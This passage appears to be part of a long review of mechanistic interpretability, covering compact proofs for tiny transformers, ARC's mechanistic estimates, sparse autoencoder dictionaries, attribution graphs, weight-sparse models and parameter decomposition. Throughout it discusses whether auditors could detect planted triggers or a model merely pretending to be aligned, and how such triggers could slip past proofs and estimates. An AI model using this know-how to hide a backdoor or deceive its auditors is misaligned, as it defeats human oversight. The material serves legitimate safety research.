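Each proof relies on a program $C$ that reads a network's parameters and returns a number, together with a mathematical argument that

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of this design.}$$

Researchers prove the inequality once and then run the program on the network they care about. The complete proof consists of the argument and a record of the run. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They measure its tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy. They leave the small difference between exact arithmetic and computers' rounded arithmetic for future work.

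Because the inequality holds for every network, a mistaken interpretation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. An auditor could therefore use an explanation from an AI system she doesn't trust, as long as she trusts the program that checks it. Compact proofs also let researchers measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi value them.

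In the brute-force proof, $C$ runs the network on all 16.8 million lists. This takes about $10^{14}$ operations and gives the exact accuracy, but requires no understanding of the network.

An intermediate proof uses the fact that attention produces an average. For the earlier list 5, 20, 50, 12, the network gives its answer at the last position, so the proof keeps the 12 there and checks simpler lists in which the other positions contain only 50s and 5s, or only 50s and 20s. If the network answers 50 on all of these, it also answers 50 on the original list. Roughly speaking, a mixture of 5s and 20s can't pull the average further from the right answer than the worse of the two could alone.

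Each simpler list contains at most three different numbers, and there are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ ways to choose them. The proof also assumes the worst possible order, which lowers the guarantee only slightly because order hardly affects the network's output. The proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with $v^3$, whatever the length of the list.

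The shortest proofs consider only pairs of numbers. They treat all numbers far enough below the largest as a group and assume the worst about its members. They also take the worst case for different parts of the network separately, and these worst cases may contradict each other. Suppose one part adds $y$ to a score and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 63 and each part is off by at most 1. The total can't fall below −2, but adding the two separate worst cases gives −65, because $y$ is taken to be 0 in the first part and 63 in the second.

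Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. In the example, the two $y$s then cancel, and the bound is no worse than −4. For the real networks, this trick raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

They also tried to save work by simplifying the table of attention scores. In this 64-by-64 table, one pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so they can compute that pattern exactly and put a limit on the rest. If they treat the direct effect of the last number similarly, the guarantee drops to 28.3 per cent.

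| Proof | How the cost grows | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{K+1}Kd$ | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | $v^3K^2$ | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Pairs only | $v^2K^2 + v^2d$ | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Pairs only, with simplified attention and direct effect | $v^2K^2 + vd + v^2d$ | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

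Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the network's activations, which is 32. The last proof takes about as many operations as the one above it because neither can check the copying step in few operations. Gross and colleagues know that this part of the network copies numbers, but they don't know how it does this with only 32 dimensions for 64 numbers. An accurate label is enough to predict what the part does, but a shorter proof would require knowing how it works.

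### What happens as proofs get shorter

Gross and colleagues applied 102 proof strategies to 151 networks trained from different random starting points: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter proofs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. They attribute this to the information usually lost when a network is compressed, because a proof has to allow for the worst effect that loss could have.

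Some of the short proofs assume that a single pattern accounts for the attention scores, which is closer to the truth for some networks than for others. Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantees were tighter for networks that fit this assumption better. For one type, the degree of fit accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness. Across types, however, the proofs that use the most understanding give the weakest guarantees, because they also compress the most.

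The last column of the table shows how many numbers someone would still have to look up if the proof's assumptions were exactly right. Brute force treats the network as a list of 64 ratings for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The shortest proofs reduce this to roughly 8,000. That greatly compresses the network's behaviour, but 8,000 is also about the number of parameters, so it would not satisfy someone who wants an explanation shorter than the network.

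The savings in computation grow with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, the cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent. Checking that by brute force would take an unrealistic amount of computation. The true accuracy, estimated by random sampling, was about 99.5 per cent.

### Why small errors ruin a proof

Gross and colleagues identify what they call compounding structureless noise as a key obstacle to proof. The noise consists of small contributions with no known pattern. They may be harmless in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up in the same direction.

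The network computes its table of attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated out the strongest patterns in each matrix, which left a remainder that is also a product of four matrices. In the network they studied most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85, but finding this out requires multiplying the matrices, which they wanted to avoid. If they instead bound the effect of each matrix separately and multiply the bounds, they can only guarantee that the change is below about 43.

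The limit is so loose because every matrix stretches some directions more than others. Multiplying the limits assumes that the direction the first matrix stretches most is also the one the second stretches most, and so on through all four. In a trained network, directions that have no reason to line up usually don't, but this tendency isn't enough for a proof.

Dividing both figures by $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ converts them to the scale on which attention rises by 1.24 per step. The true error is then about 0.33, too small to make the network attend more to 49 than to 50. The guaranteed limit is about 7.6, or just over six steps, so a proof that relied on it could no longer show that 50 gets more attention than 44. Such a proof would not cover any list with another number one to six below the largest, which is about a third of all lists.

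The looser limit is 23 times the true error after four matrices. If it kept loosening at the same rate, it would be more than $10^{13}$ times the true error after forty. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound. If so, even a perfect description of everything orderly in a network wouldn't lead to a short proof, because the proof would also need to show that the disorderly part doesn't cause large errors.

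### Reading a layer as an integral

The Max-of-K networks have no MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that contain a large share of a language model's parameters. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a transformer that has one MLP layer and adds two numbers modulo 59. Researchers had studied networks like this for years and could describe the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but they had to try every pair of numbers to confirm how the layer turns one into the other.

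The network represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. It does this at several frequencies, so that one step in the number may move the position by 12 fifty-ninths of a turn, or by 18. Averaging the positions of $a$ and $b$ gives a point whose angle is half of what the sum requires, and the MLP layer has to double it. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons do this by approximating an integral:

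$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right] \cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $c$ is a possible answer, $k$ is the frequency, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer, $a+b$ modulo 59. An integral can be estimated by cutting the area under a curve into thin rectangles and adding them up, and each neuron contributes one rectangle, with its own angle $\phi$.

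This greatly reduces the computation needed to check the layer. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the error of each rectangle depends only on its width and its distance from the neuron's angle. One limit on the total error therefore applies to every choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons, whereas brute force has to evaluate the neurons on all 3,481 pairs.

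For the network's four main frequencies, the actual error is 3 to 5 per cent of the integral's average size, while the guaranteed limit is 48 to 70 per cent. Any limit below 100 per cent gives some information about the layer, but these are 11 to 16 times the true error. Much of the difference arises because errors from gaps between rectangles partly cancel errors from nearby overlaps, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this with little computation. The limits apply only to the integral, so they don't guarantee that the network adds correctly.

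The interpretation held for most of the other networks they trained. In 100 out of 151, every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched, as the interpretation requires. Those 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the actual errors were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of these frequencies.

Looking this closely at the layer also explained why the network's outputs are no worse when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Averaging positions works badly for these inputs because the average is close to the centre and has no clear direction. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond faintly to a second frequency, twice their main one, and that this adds to the correct answer in exactly the cases where averaging fails. Dismissing the faint response as noise would have led to the wrong conclusion about those inputs.

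### True labels that guarantee nothing

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare competing explanations of networks that combine permutations. Given two rearrangements of five objects, the network has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and therefore 14,400 pairs of inputs.

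Researchers had already explained such networks in two ways that seemed to conflict. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and converts the result back into a permutation. Stander and colleagues later argued that each neuron sorts permutations into classes, such as those that send the first object to third place, and helps rule out answers from one class.

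Wu and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, much as rotating a square shuffles its corners. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and together the neurons cover every pair. An ideal network of this kind therefore has a symmetry, which is that its rating of an answer $z$ for inputs $x$ and $y$ depends only on the combination $x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1}$, where $\star$ means doing one permutation after the other. If the ideal network is right about one pair of inputs, it is right about all 14,400, so a single run is enough to check it.

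The real network is only close to the ideal one, so the proof also has to bound the difference between them. For each pair of inputs, it compares the correct answer's lead in the ideal network with the largest reduction that difference could cause. If the lead is larger, the real network must be right about that pair. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which the lead is larger.

For 45 of the 100 networks Wu and colleagues trained, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. For about half of the networks it guaranteed nothing. When they inspected these failures, they found that many of the networks departed from the explanation, for instance because they lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors, so the failed proofs had revealed gaps in the researchers' understanding.

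The explanation based on classes gave no guarantee for any of the networks, even though it described individual neurons accurately in all of them. It doesn't specify how large the neurons' effects are or how they combine, so a proof has to assume the worst case for both. This is a real example of the problem that worries Gauderis and colleagues, that descriptions can be correct for each part but explain little about the whole.

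Wu and colleagues caution against reading too much into a failed proof, though, because whoever translates an informal explanation into a program may be more pessimistic than necessary. Experiments, by contrast, can appear to support a wrong explanation. Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation by altering parts of the network, and the results seemed to fit. Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on a network that they knew the explanation couldn't describe, and the results also seemed to fit.

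### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that settling for guarantees about typical cases may help. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has pursued this idea further. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026, is meant to test how well anyone can do this. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. At the time of release, the largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but had not succeeded.

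ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its structure. Suppose that 100 small errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1, affect a network's score, and that the correct answer leads by 3. A proof has to allow for a total error of 10, so it can't guarantee that the correct answer stays ahead. But if the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the total will typically be around 1, and the chance that it wipes out the lead is only about 1 in 700. An estimate can use that figure, although it will be wrong if the errors are related in a way nobody noticed.

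Making such an estimate is less demanding than writing a proof, because the estimate may turn out to be wrong, but more demanding than inspecting and labelling neurons, because it has to produce a number that researchers can check.

ARC scores these estimates in two ways. The more practical is to compare them with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is $p$, the average squared error of an estimate from $n$ random trials is

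$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The 432-parameter network is 95.3 per cent accurate, so 10,000 trials typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To match sampling, an estimate deduced from the parameters would have to be equally close using the same amount of computation. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC proposes to add noise to the parameters and average the estimate's squared error over many altered copies of the network.

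The other score, surprise accounting, closely resembles the two-part formula for description length. It adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC says a network is fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no choices training had to get right. This is a version of the compression standard with a definite limit on length.

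ARC's smallest example is a ten-parameter network that compares two numbers. Its output follows a different linear rule in each of six input regions. In four of them, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network is right except when the numbers are almost equal, because two coefficients match to within 1 part in 2,048. From this ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of trials to estimate it as well.

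Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters adds 14 bits of surprise, comparing coefficients in the first four regions adds 4, and the two close matches add 11 each, for a total of 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly equals the amount of optimisation, though that is ARC's judgement rather than a measurement.

The same approach doesn't work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Going through them one by one would soon take more bits than the parameters contain. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

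The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers one at a time and has 16 neurons. ARC worked out what five of them do. After the network has read 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, for example, one neuron contains roughly 0.3, the largest number before the latest one, and another contains roughly 0.2, the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. The values of the other three are also calculated from maximums, some of which leave out one of the earlier numbers. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, better than the trained one.

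ARC still doesn't count this as an explanation of the trained network. Most of the remaining eleven neurons have dense connections, and small errors in the descriptions matter more as the neurons get more complex. ARC couldn't turn the descriptions into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, and says that even matching random sampling would be a major research breakthrough. Someone who holds the local standard might answer that the five descriptions are useful anyway because they would help explain particular outputs, even if they don't yield an estimate for the whole network.

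A good mechanistic estimate might not help anyone understand a network either. ARC wants algorithms that produce such estimates automatically, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". One use it intends is to estimate the probability of events so rare that sampling would take an impractical number of trials. This could be valuable for accidental failures. Planted triggers are harder, because whoever planted one arranged for many small effects to line up on one input, and an estimate that treats those effects as independent would be far too low.

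### From small networks to language models

In all of these studies, researchers needed compression to draw conclusions about every input with less computation than trying them all. The evidence concerns guarantees and estimates of overall accuracy, which depend on the whole network. It is much weaker evidence about whether a developer needs compression to find out why a model wrote one line of code.

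A language model lacks several of the conditions that made the small networks tractable. "The largest number in the list" has an exact definition, so a program can check whether an answer is right, but nobody has a formula that decides whether a piece of code is insecure. For the small networks, the researchers also knew the complete range of inputs and could work out most of the mechanism by hand. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach can scale, and that much depends on whether interpretability itself does. ARC points out that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, and concludes that explaining its tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model.

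A guarantee of accuracy is also weaker than a claim that a network has no planted trigger. The cubic proof for lists of four numbers leaves 4.7 per cent of them uncovered, or about 790,000 lists. Because the proof works through the lists by type, an auditor can tell which ones it leaves out and run the network on those. For lists of 20 numbers, the uncovered share is 11.6 per cent, or about $10^{35}$ lists. An auditor can't run the network on that many, and any one of them could be a planted trigger.

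## How complete and how simple explanations of language models are

Nobody has proved guarantees like these for a language model of useful size. Researchers instead measure how much of a model's performance their explanation reproduces, how many parts the explanation needs, and whether people can understand those parts. Some have built larger and larger catalogues of features, and others have looked for models, or ways of dividing models into parts, in which each behaviour has a simple explanation.

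### Catalogues of features

The best-known catalogues come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues began with a transformer that has a single layer of 512 neurons, and called it in some sense "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They mention a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations.

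They had first tried to do without a dictionary, by training models in which few neurons are active at once. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, it still responded to unrelated things. A toy example explains why. Suppose every text has exactly one of four properties, all equally common, and each property determines the next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one property, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. If it responds to two properties, the model always has to guess between two. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, is

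$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \quad \text{in the first case and} \quad \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \quad \text{in the second.}$$

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although the model has no superposition.

Bricken and colleagues want people to be able to describe when each feature is active and what it does to later layers, and they want the two descriptions to agree. This is close to the local standard. They also want coverage, meaning that the features together account for a large part of what the layer does. They looked for a single number to measure how good a dictionary of features is, starting with measures based on information theory, but found none satisfactory.

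By 2024 Anthropic's researchers were applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. A larger dictionary had entries for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Both dictionaries were for the same model, so someone with only the smaller one could have wrongly concluded that the model didn't represent those elements.

### What changes when a dictionary grows

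In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a definitive list of features, one that is unique and complete and whose entries don't split into simpler ones. If larger dictionaries only added missing features, researchers could keep enlarging them until nothing new appeared.

They compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They added an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one reconstructed activations better. If the reconstruction improved, the entry carried information that was missing from the smaller dictionary. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, and the new entry added it a second time. For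 example, if the activation has a component of 10 in some direction, and an entry from each dictionary contributes 10, the reconstruction has 20.

Larger dictionaries contained both new entries and redundant ones. Leask and colleagues went from 768 entries to 12,288 in four doublings by adding the new entries and swapping the redundant ones. Each doubling added information that the previous dictionary had missed. The experiment can't show that this would continue forever, but an auditor also can't tell from it where the list would end.

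Some of the redundant entries were more specific versions of old ones. Bricken and colleagues had seen this earlier with a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into features for letters, digits and encoded text. Other entries combined several old ones. Leask and colleagues studied these by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It broke an entry for Einstein into parts that stand for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others, so the problem of the coloured shapes also occurs in a real language model.

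The better version depends on the question. The single entry is convenient for explaining why a model mentioned Einstein, while the separate parts are more useful for checking whether it treats German scientists differently from others. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes for each task and aren't sure a definitive list exists.

Differences between dictionaries are compatible with the local standard, which only requires that each entry make sense, but they are a bigger problem for the enumeration argument. A small dictionary might have separate, harmless entries for the year 2024 and for writing code, while a larger one has an entry for code written in 2024 that is connected to security holes. An auditor could then correctly report something suspicious in the larger dictionary and nothing suspicious in the smaller one. Dictionaries of the same size can also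 differ between training runs, an instability that Barez and colleagues list among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.

### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

A catalogue of features doesn't explain how the features produce an answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, which show roughly how much each feature active on a given prompt contributed to later features and to the answer. The method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the same activations.

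Researchers have used these graphs to study various behaviours in production models, a scale that most other methods don't reach. However, Gao and colleagues point out that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend to some positions and not others. They also note that the connections between features are clean only for one prompt at a time, and that estimates of how two features are connected in general are noisy. Later work at Anthropic made progress on attention, but the explanations usually remained complicated because the computation was spread over many heads.

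A graph for one prompt may be enough for a developer to investigate one suspicious line of code. But if every prompt needs its own graph, an auditor who wants to claim that something is absent from the model still has to go through the prompts.

Even graphs for particular behaviours can be very large. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier method, based on sparse autoencoders, whose circuits had thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. Spending one minute on each of 100,000 connections would take about ten months of full-time work.

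*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises a more basic objection to transcoders. They have a different structure from the layers they replace and can represent computations that the original layers can't, so a graph may accurately describe the replacement but not the model. The graph also shows the size of each influence but not how the influences combine. For example, it could show that "2024" and "writing code" both contributed to a security hole, but not whether the model needed both or would have inserted the hole with either one alone.

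The effort to understand language models piece by piece has met only part of its own standard on a whole model. Researchers have catalogued millions of features, many of which people can understand, and have usefully explained particular answers. But nobody has shown that a catalogue is complete, and researchers still can't reliably predict from its entries alone how the features will interact on a new prompt.

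### Training a model to have simple circuits

Gao and colleagues instead trained new language models to be easier to explain, with most of their weights set to zero. After every training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix. The number it keeps falls during the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Spreading a concept over many neurons then uses up scarce connections.

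This approach mainly limits how many connections the model has, whereas the one that Bricken and colleagues abandoned limited how many neurons were active at once. Gao and colleagues also limit activity, to about a quarter of the positions they control. They found that a moderate limit helped but a stricter one made matters worse.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right token, while holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data.

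The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a single neuron or a similarly small component. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.

The sparse models are usually compared with a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 in 2022. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". It contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and explains none of the MLP layers. Leo Gao says that the sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because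 his team trained new models to be interpretable, while the earlier researchers explained an existing model.

A simple explanation can also reveal a fault. In another task, the model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is a good example of a presence claim, because the researchers used the explanation to decide where to look for a fault and confirmed it by running the model.

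### What the ablation test leaves out

Gao and colleagues found that a circuit still performed its task when they held the rest of the model at its average values, and that the model performed badly when they removed the circuit and left the rest. They calculated the averages over all the training text, which is somewhat stricter than averaging over examples of the task, as the 2022 work did.

Averages can still hide rare events. Suppose a component outside the circuit is at 0 on almost every prompt but rises to 10 on one prompt in 1,000. Its average is 0.01, and holding it there doesn't show what happens when it reaches 10. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant value with the component's value on another input, so the test would occasionally use the 10. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuits don't fully pass this test.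 Gao and colleagues think using averages loses little, but an auditor looking for a rare trigger has more reason to worry about that loss.

Understanding a circuit is also different from understanding its components. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may do something else on other text. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

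*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests weights one at a time, rather than only studying selected circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models make sense on their own, far more than in ordinary models. It also treats zero weights as trivially interpretable. If 99.9 per cent of a model's weights are zero, that share counts as interpretable before anyone has examined any of them, so the result for the nonzero weights is the informative one. A weight can play different roles in different circuits, so an explanation that is right for one task may be incomplete for the whole model.

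Small circuits make a sparse model easier to understand one task at a time, but a complete description of the model is still very long. Suppose the model has 10 million nonzero weights, one in every thousand positions. Each weight takes 16 bits, and recording its position takes about 11 more, for a total of about 270 million bits. An ordinary network with 10 million weights takes only 160 million.

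Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, in which most weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, partly because computer chips are designed to multiply dense matrices, which have few zeros. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it more capable and easier to interpret, but they haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

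To study existing models, the researchers trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a string's opening quotation mark from double to single. When they translated this change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that researchers could use the method with less compute by training a bridged sparse model only on texts that matter for safety, such as examples of deception, without trying to explain everything else.

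### Splitting up an ordinary model's weights

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in an existing model. Bushnaq, Sharkey and their colleagues have developed three versions. They used the first two, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition (APD and SPD), mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they apply the third, VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the largest they had decomposed.

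The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple matrices and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each part $c$ reads from one direction in the activations, $V_c$, and writes to one direction, $U_c$. Training keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small. The method can handle superposition because it allows more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

The parts must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any one token. A separate network estimates each part's importance, $g_c$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the part by any number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 should leave the model's output nearly the same. A part with an importance of 1 must therefore stay as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can be weakened or removed. A further penalty favours parts that matter on few tokens, because a part that matters often may combine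 several unrelated jobs.

The output has to stay the same for every combination of permitted changes. Suppose one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing them only together would wrongly make both seem unimportant, because the score wouldn't change, but removing either one alone changes it by 5. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so during training an adversary searches for the ones that change the output most.

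This requirement also discourages the splitting that occurs in dictionaries. If training replaced one mechanism with five narrow versions, each for different inputs, the adversary could switch on all five at once and make their combined output much too large. Bushnaq and his colleagues tested this by varying the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number. The number used at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used almost all their entries, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

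This is the best evidence so far that a language model might have a definite list of parts, though the detailed comparison covers only one small model. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the method, like a sparse dictionary, could miss a part that responds only to a secret trigger.

### How much the parts explain

By a slightly different count, the decomposition uses 9,972 parts, of which about 205 matter for an average token. To check whether the parts make sense, the team gave a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When the team ignored very low importance values, the parts did about as well as features from ordinary transcoders.

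They also measured how well the model works with only the important parts. The typical probability it gives to the correct next token falls from 6.7 to 5.3 per cent. The original model was already this good after about 12 per cent of its training, so the explanation leaves out much of what the model learned later. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries reduced that model to the level it had reached after 10 per cent of its training, although the two models are too different for the figures to be strictly comparable.

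The 205 parts used for a single token contain between 1 and 3 per cent as many numbers as the matrices that the method decomposed. But all 9,972 parts together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, while the original matrices contain 28 million. Like sparse dictionaries, the method shortens the description of how the network processes each input, but it does not clearly shorten the description of the whole network.

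The team also examined how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 0.586. The smallest set of parts they found that produces this prediction has six. Some carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the rest respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. People hope for explanations this short, but this one fails once other parts of the model are allowed to interfere. An explanation that could withstand an adversary needed 150 parts.

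| Treatment of the parts outside the explanation | Probability of "her" with 6 parts | Probability of "her" with 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Kept at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Kept at the most damaging strengths found | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts are enough to produce "her", but not enough to counteract the other parts of the model that favour different words. They give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that they leave out something that normally lowers that probability. The team believes that much of the published work on circuits has the same weakness. Gao and colleagues also find their circuits by shutting off everything else, so the same concern seems to apply to their work, although their models have far fewer connections through which other parts could interfere.

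Even the explanation with 150 parts isn't complete, and the team didn't try to understand all of it. For "The prince lost his crown", they needed 160 parts, 95 of which also appear in the explanation for the princess sentence. Together, the two sentences need 215 parts instead of 310. This fits the hope that explanations of single prompts can be combined into an explanation of the whole model that grows more slowly than the number of prompts. But we would expect a lot of overlap between two almost identical sentences.

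### How much interference an explanation should withstand

Like the explanation with six parts, the whole decomposition treats some parts as unimportant that are very important in combination. An adversary searching for damaging changes to the supposedly unimportant parts moderately alters the model's predictions after 20 steps. After 320 steps, the predictions bear almost no relation to the original ones.

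Bushnaq and his colleagues want more robustness but doubt that complete robustness is the right goal. A model contains many tiny, accidental effects that normally cancel out, but an adversary can choose the few combinations in which they add up. The proofs about small networks became weak for a similar reason. An explanation that had to cover every such combination could be too long to use. They suggest requiring only that a decomposition withstand the changes people would realistically make when studying or editing a model.

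Understanding only a network's pieces is a sensible approach to editing. In one experiment, researchers changed the direction a single part writes to, so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. They only needed to know what that part did. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples still gave better results with fewer side effects, and the researchers admit that they chose an unusually easy case. This approach is less reassuring for an auditor looking for planted triggers.

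Researchers looking for simple explanations haven't met their own standard on a whole language model either. They have found small circuits for selected tasks in specially trained models, and a list of parts for a small model trained in the ordinary way. Bushnaq and his colleagues say they haven't yet explained how their model computes its answers. Their graphs show which parts influence which others, but nobody could use them to calculate the output without running the model.

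### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao thinks researchers should keep trying anyway. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and together they can be misleading. A debugger shows programmers the program's internal state, and they often discover several mistaken assumptions at once. He thinks looking inside a model would be most useful when different explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that means well and one that is only pretending to might give identical answers in every test.

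He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones. A programmer who fixes a fault by changing settings until it disappears doesn't know when it will come back. Developers who know why a safety method works, by contrast, have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

Gao argues that the field can measure its progress even though nobody has a precise definition of full understanding. He takes the zero scores on the strictest tests to mean that there is plenty of room for improvement, and wants researchers to move to stricter tests as their techniques get better. But researchers have an incentive to publish impressive results on easy tests, so Gao thinks the field should give more credit for rigour.

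Gao acknowledges that his own work is far from the goal. Neurons and connections chosen at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team selected. The team explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. At that rate, explaining 10,000 behaviours would take one researcher about 40 years, even if they were all as simple as these. The team thinks automated methods may be necessary.

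His next target is a version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, that people can fully interpret. He hopes it will contain patterns that recur in larger models and will make an interpretable GPT-2 easier to build. One commenter who shares his view says an approach is promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, better methods would still not produce short explanations, and auditors would have to work with long ones.

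## Audits of models with deliberately planted behaviours

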